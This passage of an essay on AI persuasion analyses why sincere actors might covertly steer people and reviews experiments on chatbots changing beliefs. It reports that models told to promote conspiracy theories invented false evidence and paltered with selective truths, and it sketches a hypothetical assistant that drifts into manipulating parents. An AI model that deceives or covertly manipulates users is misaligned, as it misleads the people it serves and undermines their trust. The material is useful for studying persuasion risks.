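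The cancelling also requires an opposing side. Elections always have one, but many questions that people ask an assistant have no organised opposition.

### The assistant that people already use

An assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult every day already has their attention, and some of their trust because it is useful. Its owner doesn't need to buy an audience, and on many subjects no rival takes part in the conversation. This is the best reply to the sceptics because it holds even if they are right about attention and trust.

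The sceptics answer that users leave a product that lectures or misleads them. Mercier expects people to notice when a source relies on lies or exaggeration to be compelling, and to stop listening to it. Competition helps because a second newspaper in a town would expose errors that the only newspaper could get away with. Simon and Altay concede that a company could slant its own assistant for political reasons, but they expect people would notice all but the subtlest attempts, and that a public and legal backlash would follow. They also cite a 2024 survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news, though they expect trust to grow as the systems become more accurate.

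Simon and Altay find little evidence that even spouses change each other's politics much, and they think an AI companion would be more likely to adopt its user's views than to change them. A company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to build it that way. Such a companion would make people more confident in what they already believed, without moving the population in any one direction.

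The threat of losing users probably stops a company from preaching to them about subjects on which they have strong opinions, but it is a weaker limit on subjects where they have none. A user who asks which of two unfamiliar policies is better gets no later feedback showing that the answer was slanted, and most shoppers in the experiment on sponsored products didn't notice that the assistant was promoting anything. Simon and Altay's prediction leaves out the subtlest attempts, which are the ones worth making for an owner who wants influence.

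People also need an alternative before they can leave. *Don't Panic Yet* is about democracies, and *Misinformation reloaded?* relies mostly on evidence from wealthy ones with competitive media. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that Russia's government had mainly succeeded in keeping foreign media from changing Russians' minds about the invasion of Ukraine. He said that for people who don't follow the news closely, a government needs only "one official channel that they're going to watch anyway". In a country that blocks foreign AI systems, a state-approved assistant could become that channel.

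## The view that people sure of their own values will be tempted to use it

Sceptics and pessimists disagree about what persuasive AI can do. The temptation claim is about who would want to use it.

According to the temptation claim, people with scruples will also want to use AI persuasion, partly because of their scruples. Warnings about misuse usually involve someone with bad intentions. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that far more capable models could bring many people round to almost any ideology, and he imagines "an unscrupulous leader" using them to secure loyalty.

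### The case as a sincere actor would make it

The director of a large foundation might be certain that hitting children does them lasting harm, in a country where most parents do it. Her foundation could pay for a free AI assistant for new parents. It would give good answers about sleep, fevers and feeding, and it would steer parents away from hitting whenever discipline came up.

The alternative is a ban, which would mean police visits, prosecutions and some children in care. A conversation is much kinder, and parents can still say no. John Stuart Mill similarly wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a reason to argue with him or persuade him, but not to compel him.

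The assistant is also cheap, and few people would notice the steering, because a parent who asks about tantrums sees only one helpful reply. And while she waits, parents go on hitting their children, some of whom will grow up to hit their own. Before long she feels that she would have to justify *not* building it.

She could start by having the assistant present only accurate evidence. Her staff then compare parents' opinions before and after the conversations. They find that more parents change their minds if the assistant leaves out the studies that found weak effects, and still more do if it hints that their child is becoming afraid of them. If she adopts both changes, the assistant will have gone from rational persuasion to manipulation. But she believes each change spares some children, so her values never give her a clear reason to stop.

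The director could be equally certain that small children suffer if their mothers go out to work, or that they will be damned without the right religion, and the rest of her reasoning would be the same. Anyone who approved of the first assistant but objects to an assistant based on either of these beliefs needs a reason other than disagreement with the director.

### Plato, Sidgwick and Bernays

Earlier writers made much the same case, mostly to defend the persuader. In *The Republic*, Plato's Socrates designs a just city and proposes "just one royal lie" to hold it together. The founders would tell the citizens that they all grew inside the earth and are therefore siblings, and that God put gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and brass and iron into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates hesitates to say this, but he thinks the belief would make people care more for the city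 and for one another.

The rulers who would maintain the lie are the people who have proved hardest to persuade. Socrates would test them from childhood to see whether argument, pleasure or fear could shake their conviction that they must do what is best for the city, and he would reject anyone who wavered. He hopes these rulers will believe the lie too. If they did, after a few generations nobody in the city would know that it was false.

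The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave another argument for secrecy in *Methods of Ethics*. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, and one effect of an act is the example it sets. A lie may do good if nobody hears of it but do harm if it becomes known, because others copy it and people stop trusting each other. Sidgwick concluded that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, and that utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly secret too. The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned the idea as "Government House utilitarianism", the morality of a colonial governor who believes he knows what is best for his subjects. Two more recent utilitarians, De Lazari-Radek and Singer, defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences seems bound to accept that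 secrecy sometimes determines whether an act is right.

The American publicist Edward Bernays (1928), in *Propaganda*, called the intelligent manipulation of mass opinion an important part of democratic society. His 1947 essay *The Engineering of Consent* justified it on the grounds that the average American adult had only six years of schooling and that in a crisis a leader often "cannot wait for the people" to understand. He thought better schools would not end the need, since the public would always lag behind on some subjects. He wanted persuasion to supplement education, not replace it, and held that public relations advisers should promote only ideas they could respect. That rule would not restrain people who sincerely believe in the ideas they promote.

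These projects were slow and needed many people. Socrates did not expect the first generation to believe his story, and Bernays's method began with painstaking research into what each section of the public wanted and whom it listened to. An AI assistant can learn what one parent wants and fears during a conversation.

### What it is worth to be 90% sure

An example with invented numbers shows the problem with acting on confidence alone. An actor is 90% sure that its values are right. Spreading them has a value of +100 if they are right and −100 if they are wrong, and doing nothing has a value of 0. The expected value of spreading them is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = +80, so the actor goes ahead despite a 10% chance, by its own estimate, that its values are wrong.

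If ten such actors have incompatible values and each is 90% sure of its own, each expects +80. But at most one can be right, so their average chance of being right is at most 10%, and the average expected result is at most 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80.

All ten have done the arithmetic correctly, but their 90% figures can't all be well founded, and no actor can tell from how certain it feels whether its own figure is well founded.

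An actor could reply that the other nine have thought less carefully, and sometimes be right. Someone who is certain that slavery is wrong shouldn't become unsure because a slave owner is equally certain of the opposite. The example can't show which of the ten is mistaken, but it is more useful to someone choosing a rule for everyone, because a rule that lets people use persuasive AI if they are sure of their values would let all ten use it.

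The result also depends on how much harm it does to spread the wrong values. The harm could be small, because movements that disagree about God may all want people to feed their children and keep their promises. If it were only 10, the average could be as high as +1. The harm would be much larger if success were very hard to undo. If it were 900, even the single actor who is 90% sure would expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, and would have no reason to act.

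This is probably the best argument to put to a sincere actor, because the actor can accept it without deferring to anyone. The actor only has to consider what would happen in the one case in ten where they are wrong. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman warn against making permanent choices early, particularly changes that could by mistake remove people's will to reverse them. Successful persuasion can remove that will, since people seldom want to lose a value they have come to hold.

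Mill's argument against censorship also applies to the 90%. He held that we are entitled to rely on a belief only because others have been free to attack it and have failed. People who silence their critics therefore lose the means of finding their own errors. Persuasion leaves critics free to speak, but if it works well enough, few critics remain. If the director surveys parents after five years and finds that most agree with her, she learns very little, because many of them are repeating what her assistant told them.

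People who read a good book also repeat its arguments. Their agreement serves Mill's purpose only if they would have rejected bad arguments. If the assistant can convince parents equally well whether or not the evidence supports its claims, she learns nothing from their agreement.

### Why rivals make restraint harder

The director may have a rival who thinks children need firm physical discipline and who could also build an assistant. Suppose that if neither builds one, nothing changes and both score 0. If only one builds an assistant, the builder expects +80 and the other, who thinks the builder's values are harmful, expects −80. If both build one, the assistants cancel each other out and each side loses 10 in money and public trust.

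Whatever the rival does, the director does better by building. She gets +80 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −10 instead of −80 if it builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −10, when they could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to hold back would help only if each side could check that the other was keeping it, and it is hard to check what an assistant tells people in private. Suspicion alone can therefore start the race. Sincerity may make the race worse, because the director thinks her rival's success would hurt children, and she is less willing to tolerate that than a company is to tolerate losing money to a competitor.

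Bernays argued in 1947 that because demagogues could use the techniques of persuasion as successfully as anyone else, a responsible leader had to master them and outmanoeuvre opponents in the public interest. Amodei makes a similar argument about states. He supports giving democracies powerful AI to resist autocracies, and wants democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from within. But he calls domestic mass propaganda a bright red line, and would have democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. It is less clear whether he would let a democracy use AI to turn a hostile state's population against its rulers, since that could count as either disruption or propaganda.

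Actors can also get a bad result when they all want the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider several agents who care only about the common good, any of whom could take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

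Suppose ten charities all want what is best for children. Each could release the same persuasive assistant, which would do slightly more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would do more good and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% if there were only one charity. Any charity that releases it has overestimated the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

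Persuasion doesn't fit this model perfectly. If one charity released a dangerous virus, the others couldn't take it back, but if it released a persuasive chatbot, they could argue against what the chatbot said. The curse matters most when the first use of AI persuasion is one that others can't ignore. If nine out of ten actors are willing to hold back for as long as everyone else does, the tenth decides when the race begins, and that actor is likely to be the most overconfident of the ten.

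Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent in this position would give weight to others' decisions not to act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes their view of unilateral action and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Conformity would have been bad advice for the first abolitionists. But an abolitionist who gives up a covert persuasion tool can still make speeches and print pamphlets, so the principle restricts people much less here than it would if it applied to dissent in general.

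### Governments, companies, movements and AI safety advocates

Elected governments have a better claim than most to promote their values. Bernays wrote that we expect elected officials to try to engineer our consent to their measures, and few people object when a health ministry campaigns against smoking. But a government's claim to act comes from voters' approval. If it uses AI to produce that approval, it is partly giving itself the authority to act, even if it sincerely believes in the policy.

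**AI companies.** A company that runs an assistant has to decide how it will answer questions about abortion or immigration, and almost any answer will influence someone. Its staff could therefore tilt the answers towards their own views without feeling that they had decided to persuade anyone. In one of the pessimistic scenarios that Barnes wrote in 2021, most of the people involved mean well. Western technology companies come under pressure, partly from their own employees' ideologies, to stop the spread of fake news. They build systems that reply to false posts, and improve the replies by measuring how well they work. This ends up very close to training the systems to persuade, with experts and authorities supplying the target beliefs.

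Amodei lists AI companies among the actors that worry him, and says they could use their products to "brainwash" their users. He thinks they are less dangerous than states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious. Persuading users is an exception, since a company already talks to them every day. A company whose staff believe the world is safer if they, rather than a more careless rival, build the most powerful AI also has a sincere reason to win the public over to that belief, as well as a large financial one.

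Delay matters most to **political movements**, because an election has a date and the other side may do great harm if it wins. The researchers who ran the 2026 experiments, whom Clark quotes, hoped that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. That would be fairer, but it would also mean more actors could start a race. In the charities example, the chance that at least one misjudges and goes ahead is 65% with ten charities and over 99% with fifty.

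AI safety advocates who believe that superhuman AI could kill everyone have an unusually strong reason to use whatever works, since almost any harm looks small beside extinction. Two of these advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describe the temptation in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall conversations some years ago in which some senior figures in AI suggested using an AI with strong rhetorical skills to convince politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development.

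Yudkowsky and Soares want such a ban but reject the plan, first on ethical grounds. They say lawmakers in Washington have been surprisingly receptive when people simply tell them the truth. They also doubt the plan could work, because if one leader came out of a room with all his views changed, nobody would volunteer to go in next. An AI that could still succeed would have to understand people so well that it would itself be dangerous. So if good arguments are enough, advocates should present them now, and if they aren't, the plan requires the kind of AI it is meant to prevent.

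This reply leaves out a middle case. The systems that beat champion debaters in the 2026 experiments did so largely by producing relevant information faster than a person can type, which doesn't require a system that could convince anyone of anything. An advocate could use a system like that on thousands of voters or legislative aides today. The objection about dangerous capabilities is weak against that plan, so the case against it rests mainly on the ethical objection.

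The report is second-hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't name anyone, so it shows that people in the field had the idea but not how many took it seriously.

### Whether sincerity adds anything to greed

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the people who suggested the plan hadn't thought it through and mostly wanted a justification for racing ahead with AI. Sidgwick similarly suspected that professions that excuse themselves from ordinary moral rules had usually done so for their own convenience, not for the good of the community. If this is generally true, the people who use persuasive AI will be driven by greed and the wish for power, and will only be telling themselves that they are sincere.

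Even so, greed doesn't explain everything. The foundation director gains nothing for herself, so a list of dangerous actors that included only the greedy would leave her out. Sincere causes also find helpers more easily. Amodei notes that autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that most people will only go so far in treating others inhumanely. Those who believe in the cause will go further. This advantage shrinks, though, if AI can do the work that once needed willing staff.

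Sincere actors also want the beliefs they spread to last. A company that sells running shoes doesn't care what its customers believe once they have paid, and it will stop advertising to them when the ads cost more than they bring in. The director wants parents to go on believing what she has told them and to teach it to their children, and she will pay for that without expecting a return. This gives sincere actors much more reason than greedy ones to aim at lock-in, though greedy actors are the more obvious suspects for fraud.

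Sincere actors might also use the tool on themselves. Kokotajlo's list of persuasion tools was mostly about influencing others, but he expected that some people would also use them to strengthen their belief in an ideology they already held. A cynic would have no reason to do this. A movement that did it would lose the doubts that might otherwise hold it back, much as Plato's rulers would if they came to believe the lie.

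On the other hand, sincere people can change their minds about what does good. Evidence that the assistant was harming families would give the director a reason to shut it down, but a swindler wouldn't care. Sincere people's values may also rule out manipulation, and some want a kind of agreement that manipulation can't produce, such as a church that wants converts who believe freely. So sincerity probably increases the number of people who consider using persuasive AI but reduces the share who go through with it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

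### What might hold a sincere actor back

Moral uncertainty restrains only people who feel it. In the earlier example, an actor who was 90% sure had no reason to act once a mistake would do nine times as much harm as success would do good. For an actor who is 99.9% sure, the harm would have to be 999 times the good. This consideration therefore least restrains the most certain actors, who would do the most damage if they were wrong. If actors with doubts hold back, only the certain ones will be left to use AI persuasion.

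Fear of exposure may deter sincere actors more than cynical ones, because exposure could damage their cause as well as their reputation. If a newspaper revealed what the director's assistant was doing, parents might distrust everyone who advises against hitting children, including those who had been honest. Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be confident that breaking a generally useful rule would do no harm. He added that concealment usually weakens a person's own habit of telling the truth.

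But exposure may come too late. Bernays, who believed that only those who deserve goodwill can keep it in the long run, admitted that others can hold it "long enough to do a lot of damage". A movement that thinks the next election will decide everything may not care what people find out afterwards.

The philosopher Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality*, a reply to De Lazari-Radek and Singer, defends the stricter standard that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance. Under this standard, the director should ask whether she could defend a rule that let any foundation secretly steer parents, if parents could read the rule. Unlike fear of exposure, the standard applies even if nobody could ever discover the persuasion. It would rule out most hidden persuasion and allow a chatbot that openly argues for a cause, but it only restrains people who accept it.

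Sincere actors could do better by cooperating than by racing. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of dividing the resources of a future with digital minds, some of which could turn those resources into far more wellbeing than humans can. One side wants everything to go to these minds, and the other wants everything to go to humans. If the digital minds received 99.99% and humans 0.01%, the first side would get about 99.99% of what it wanted. The second side might also get over 90% of what it wanted, because the future would be so rich. Both sides should prefer this split to a contest in which one of them gets nothing, whether they see it as a hedge against being wrong or just as a good deal.

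A deal this good is possible because the two sides need very different amounts to be satisfied. But rival persuaders often want the same people to believe opposite things. If two churches each want to save everyone, no division of the population would come close to satisfying both, though they could still agree not to use persuasive AI to compete for followers and so avoid spending resources on a race.

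Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a bargain that appeals to people who are sure they are right. Before anyone knows what an accurate and neutral AI would conclude, each side has a reason to help build one, because each believes the evidence supports it. If the director is right about hitting, an assistant that reports the evidence fairly should persuade many parents, and it won't help her rival. Her certainty seemed to be a reason to manipulate people, but it is just as much a reason to think she doesn't need to.

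She might still think that parents would take too long to change their minds. And even if evidence can show whether hitting harms children, it can't settle how much weight to give parents' authority. The bargain may also fail once the AI starts giving answers. Bostrom and Shulman expect that if the AI finds that a creed's central factual claims are false, believers may reject it and demand an AI built to share their beliefs.

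## The view that AI should be used to persuade people of true and useful things

If the evidence supports the foundation director's view, she could build an assistant that argues honestly and tells parents what it is doing. Defenders of AI persuasion want more people to do this. They think the technology could spread true beliefs at least as well as false ones, and that refusing to use it would do harm.

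### The case for patient argument

False beliefs hurt people. A mother who thinks a vaccine causes infertility may leave her daughter unprotected against cancer, and a man who thinks doctors are hiding a cure may stop his treatment. Often nobody they trust has both the time and the knowledge to go through their reasons with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had mostly failed because they didn't address each believer's own reasons. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A standard leaflet can't address all these reasons, but an AI can respond to whatever evidence each person brings up.

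Defenders also argue that holding back is not neutral. Like Bernays, they say that people without scruples, such as sellers of fake cures, will use the tool anyway.

The other part of the defence is fairness. A landlord can hire a lawyer to argue for an eviction, while the tenant often has to answer alone. The researchers whom Clark quotes on small charities and activists hoped persuasive AI would also help public defenders and people who represent themselves in court. When the researchers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, their AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers. The canvassers' team had raised more than £800,000 over the years for Save the Children, which is a large charity. A charity with two employees could not have hired them, so it has more to gain than Save the Children from an AI that does the job better.

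This argument is strongest in court, because a judge has to read what both sides submit and the tenant doesn't have to pay to reach an audience. A small charity has to pay to reach people, and a large charity with the same AI could still reach far more of them. The researchers themselves warned that AI persuasion could give more influence to those who are already powerful.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

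Most of the optimism about AI persuasion goes back to the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the believers to talk with the AI about either the theory or an unrelated subject. In the conversations about the theory, the AI had read the person's reasons and was instructed to talk them out of the belief. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and exchanged three rounds of messages with it over about eight minutes.

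Participants' belief in their theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is a fall of about 20%, enough to take someone from 80 to 64, so the average participant still thought the theory was probably true. But 27% of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

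The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. The effect of the canvassing visits in Ohio did not last that long, perhaps because both parties kept campaigning, whereas nobody was trying to restore the participants' belief in a conspiracy theory.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning to readers about the study, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The authors had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The fall in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

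Other experiments make it unlikely that those errors produced the result. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced it with his students in two independent experiments. Later studies have tended to find smaller effects, though. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points and other unfounded beliefs, such as pseudoscience, by 5. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19, and belief fell by 8 points more than in a control group. When the researchers told participants that the AI was a human, the difference was 14 points, whereas Boissin and colleagues had found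 that such labels had no effect.

The AI seems to persuade people by supplying facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The only version that failed was the one in which the AI had to persuade people without counterevidence. It used stories and metaphors instead. One participant's belief in the moon landing theory fell from 83 to 39 after the AI compared it to a thrilling book or film, but on average this version had no effect.

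### Vaccines, climate and smoking

Most people's lives change little when they stop believing a theory about the moon landing, so defenders of this view need evidence about beliefs that matter more. The best trial so far is about vaccination. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in China, where families mostly pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. They gave parents in randomly chosen school classes a chatbot for two weeks. In those classes, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other classes, a difference of about one girl for every 19 parents.

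The trial measured what parents did, which partly answers sceptics who doubt that changed beliefs lead to action. Among parents with the chatbot, 49% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 18% in the comparison group, so many seem to have checked what they heard. But the comparison group received no extra attention, so some of the effect may have come from two weeks of reminders that the vaccine exists, which text messages could have provided.

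There is less evidence on climate and smoking. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults used ChatGPT to check claims about climate change. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, which suggests that the answers may be least convincing to the people who most need them. Simon mentions quitting smoking as something AI might persuade people to do, but *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot on only 23 smokers, to see whether they would use it and what they thought of it. That sample is far too small to show whether the chatbot helps people quit.

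### Whether the truth has an advantage

In 2024 the conspiracy study looked like good news about human reason. Rand said in The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) that the effect "wasn't like mind control" and came from "following facts". Pennycook told the Los Angeles Times in 2024 that any belief "not based in good evidence could be shifted". But people can't check most of what an AI tells them during an eight-minute conversation, so the same method might work just as well with false claims.

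An honest persuader should have more and better evidence to choose from, but a dishonest one can say whatever sounds most convincing. Jones and Bergen mention earlier debate experiments in which the truth had an advantage, but they think the set-up favoured it. They propose a test that works even when nobody knows what is true. If an AI can persuade people towards either side of the same claim, its power to persuade doesn't depend on being right.

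Costello and colleagues ran such a test in 2026, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they allowed invented evidence again and tested four newer models with their normal safeguards. The table leaves out one of these, GPT-5.2, because it mostly refused to argue for the theories.

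| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Share of claims that were false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
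| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When allowed to lie, the models raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they lowered it. OpenAI's normal safeguards made no clear difference. GPT-4o tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. One participant was undecided about whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After the standard version of GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, their belief rating rose from 49 to 99.

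Although the average effects were similar, large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The misleading AI convinced many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking AI led a smaller number to more or less give it up.

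People also liked the misleading AI better than the debunking one. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative and found it less adversarial, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. Trust in AI in general rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI had argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it had argued against it. This small gap could have been due to chance in the second experiment. One analysis that pools all four experiments reports a larger increase for the debunking AI, which contradicts the rest of the paper and may be a mistake. Trust at least did not fall after the AI misled people, which does not fit well with Mercier's expectation that people notice when a source relies on lies, though he had in mind sources that people return to for much longer than one conversation.

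**Corrections.** After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI with access to the transcript went through the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The person who had reached 99 on the aircraft theory ended at 10. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled don't usually get a list of the false claims they heard. The corrections also always came last, so the researchers did not test whether a misleading AI could undo the effect of an earlier honest conversation.

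Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds, but it remained about as good at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it. It often laid out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations.

When the model did argue for a theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect, even though few of its claims were false. It did this by paltering, the psychologists' term for using true statements to give a false impression. For example, a model could accurately tell someone that American military planners proposed staging attacks in 1962 to justify invading Cuba, and let them infer that the government was behind the September 11 attacks. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, nor would it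 catch the chatbot that left out three findings about the sugar tax.

The experiment may overstate the effect of the instruction alone, because the researchers also withdrew the permission to invent evidence when they added the instruction. They did not test a model with neither the permission nor the instruction, which is the case closest to ordinary use.

In the fourth experiment, nobody told the models to be accurate, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it. It argued for the theory in only 21% of those conversations, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to mislead. Of the three models that mostly complied, Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no sign that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

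**What people would post.** In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the debunking conversations, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After the misleading ones, it rose by about 9 points with Claude and with Grok, and did not clearly change with Gemini. These models had changed private belief about as much in both directions, so people seem to be more careful about what they say in public, perhaps because being wrong there is embarrassing. If so, corrections from AI would tend to spread further than falsehoods, which would tend to stop with the person who hears them. But these were stated intentions about mock posts, and people also act on their beliefs in private, for example when they vote or turn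 down a vaccine.

Defenders can therefore claim that keeping to accurate statements weakens persuaders little when the evidence is on their side and a lot when it isn't. They can't claim that truth will win just because AI has made arguments easier to produce. A rule requiring every persuader to be accurate would favour true beliefs, though it would have to cover misleading selection of facts as well as false statements. Accuracy might weaken honest persuaders more in politics, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

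An operator who wants to mislead people will not instruct the model to be accurate, so the developer has to build that rule into the model, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.2. The developer then has a say over which beliefs the model will argue for.

### Who decides what counts as mistaken

In each of these studies, someone had to decide which beliefs the AI should argue against, and the researchers often left part of that decision to an AI. Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether participants' beliefs conflicted with expert consensus, and dropped 221 people whose beliefs did not. One participant in *Just the Facts* believed only that the Kennedy assassination "involved more complexity than the official narrative", which is vague enough to be true. The 2026 experiments included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree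 about.

Expert consensus can also be wrong. In February 2020, American health officials told the public not to wear masks. A government that had used AI that month to correct mistaken beliefs about COVID-19 would have persuaded people not to wear masks.

For recent events, someone also has to choose which facts the AI uses. When the 2024 study came out, the psychologists Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon asked whether the method would work on a theory so new that there were few facts to use against it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) offers one solution. The researchers wrote a fact-checked summary of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk for the AI to draw on, with sources including the Guardian, the BBC and CNN. Someone who distrusts those outlets could fairly object that the researchers had decided the argument by choosing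 those sources.

Values raise a harder problem because fact-checking can't settle them. Evidence can show that the HPV vaccine prevents cancer, but whether a poor family should spend its money on the vaccine also depends on what the family cares about. Similarly, knowing how fast the climate is warming doesn't settle how much people today should give up for people in a hundred years. Calling a belief "useful" assumes answers to questions like these without stating them. Anyone who is sure that a policy would do good can call belief in it useful, so this defence permits everything that the temptation claim warns about.

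Facts and values are also hard to separate in practice. A study published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, had an AI debunk antisemitic conspiracy theories, and people's attitudes to Jews changed along with their beliefs. Almost everyone would welcome that result, but an AI that picked out true, unflattering facts about another group could presumably turn people against that group.

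Defenders reply that somebody always decides what people are told. Schools choose textbooks and health services choose what to tell patients, and few people want them to stop just because experts have sometimes been wrong. If a chatbot says nothing to a man who believes in a fake cure, he will go on listening to the person who sold it to him.

That reply justifies some correction of false beliefs but sets no limit on it. A better reply is to give up the parts of persuasion that people object to. *Just the Facts* found that the conversations still reduced belief when researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and also when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade anyone. A defender can therefore disclose the aim, or even drop it, and keep most of the benefit. The AI would then be a well-informed source that answers people's own reasons and lets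 them draw the conclusion.

On questions of value, the person being persuaded can choose the goal. A smoker who signs up for help with quitting has already decided that quitting would be good for her, so nobody has to decide that for her. The vaccine chatbot would meet this standard if it told parents what the vaccine does and costs, then helped them with whatever they chose. Defenders who rely on this reply have to accept that such a chatbot might also get fewer girls vaccinated.

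This seems enough to defend an AI that openly argues about whether the moon landing happened or whether a vaccine causes infertility, but it gives very little support to using AI to win people over to a political programme. The limits may also be hard to keep to once results matter. Ballot and colleagues got a much larger effect when they told people the AI was human, so a health ministry that wanted to save lives would have a reason to tell the same lie. Researchers already told it when they secretly tested AI persuasion on Reddit.

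Public suspicion offers some protection against this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI changed people's minds less when they had been told it was politically biased. Their general trust in chatbots also fell slightly. An organisation that uses AI to push its politics therefore risks losing the audience it needs for its health advice. But the warning doesn't have to be true to have this effect, so someone selling a fake cure can protect their sales by telling customers that the chatbot is biased.

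## What one conversation with an AI does to a person's views

Evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false, but most political opinions also depend on values. The largest experiments on AI persuasion have focused on these opinions. In the largest, one typed conversation shifted people's opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and much of that shift faded within months.

### Ten points in nine minutes

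*The Levers of Political Persuasion*, published in *Science*, reports three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 76,977 British adults had more than 91,000 conversations with AI models. In each conversation, one of 19 models argued for a statement about one of 707 political issues. Participants only had to stay for two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes.

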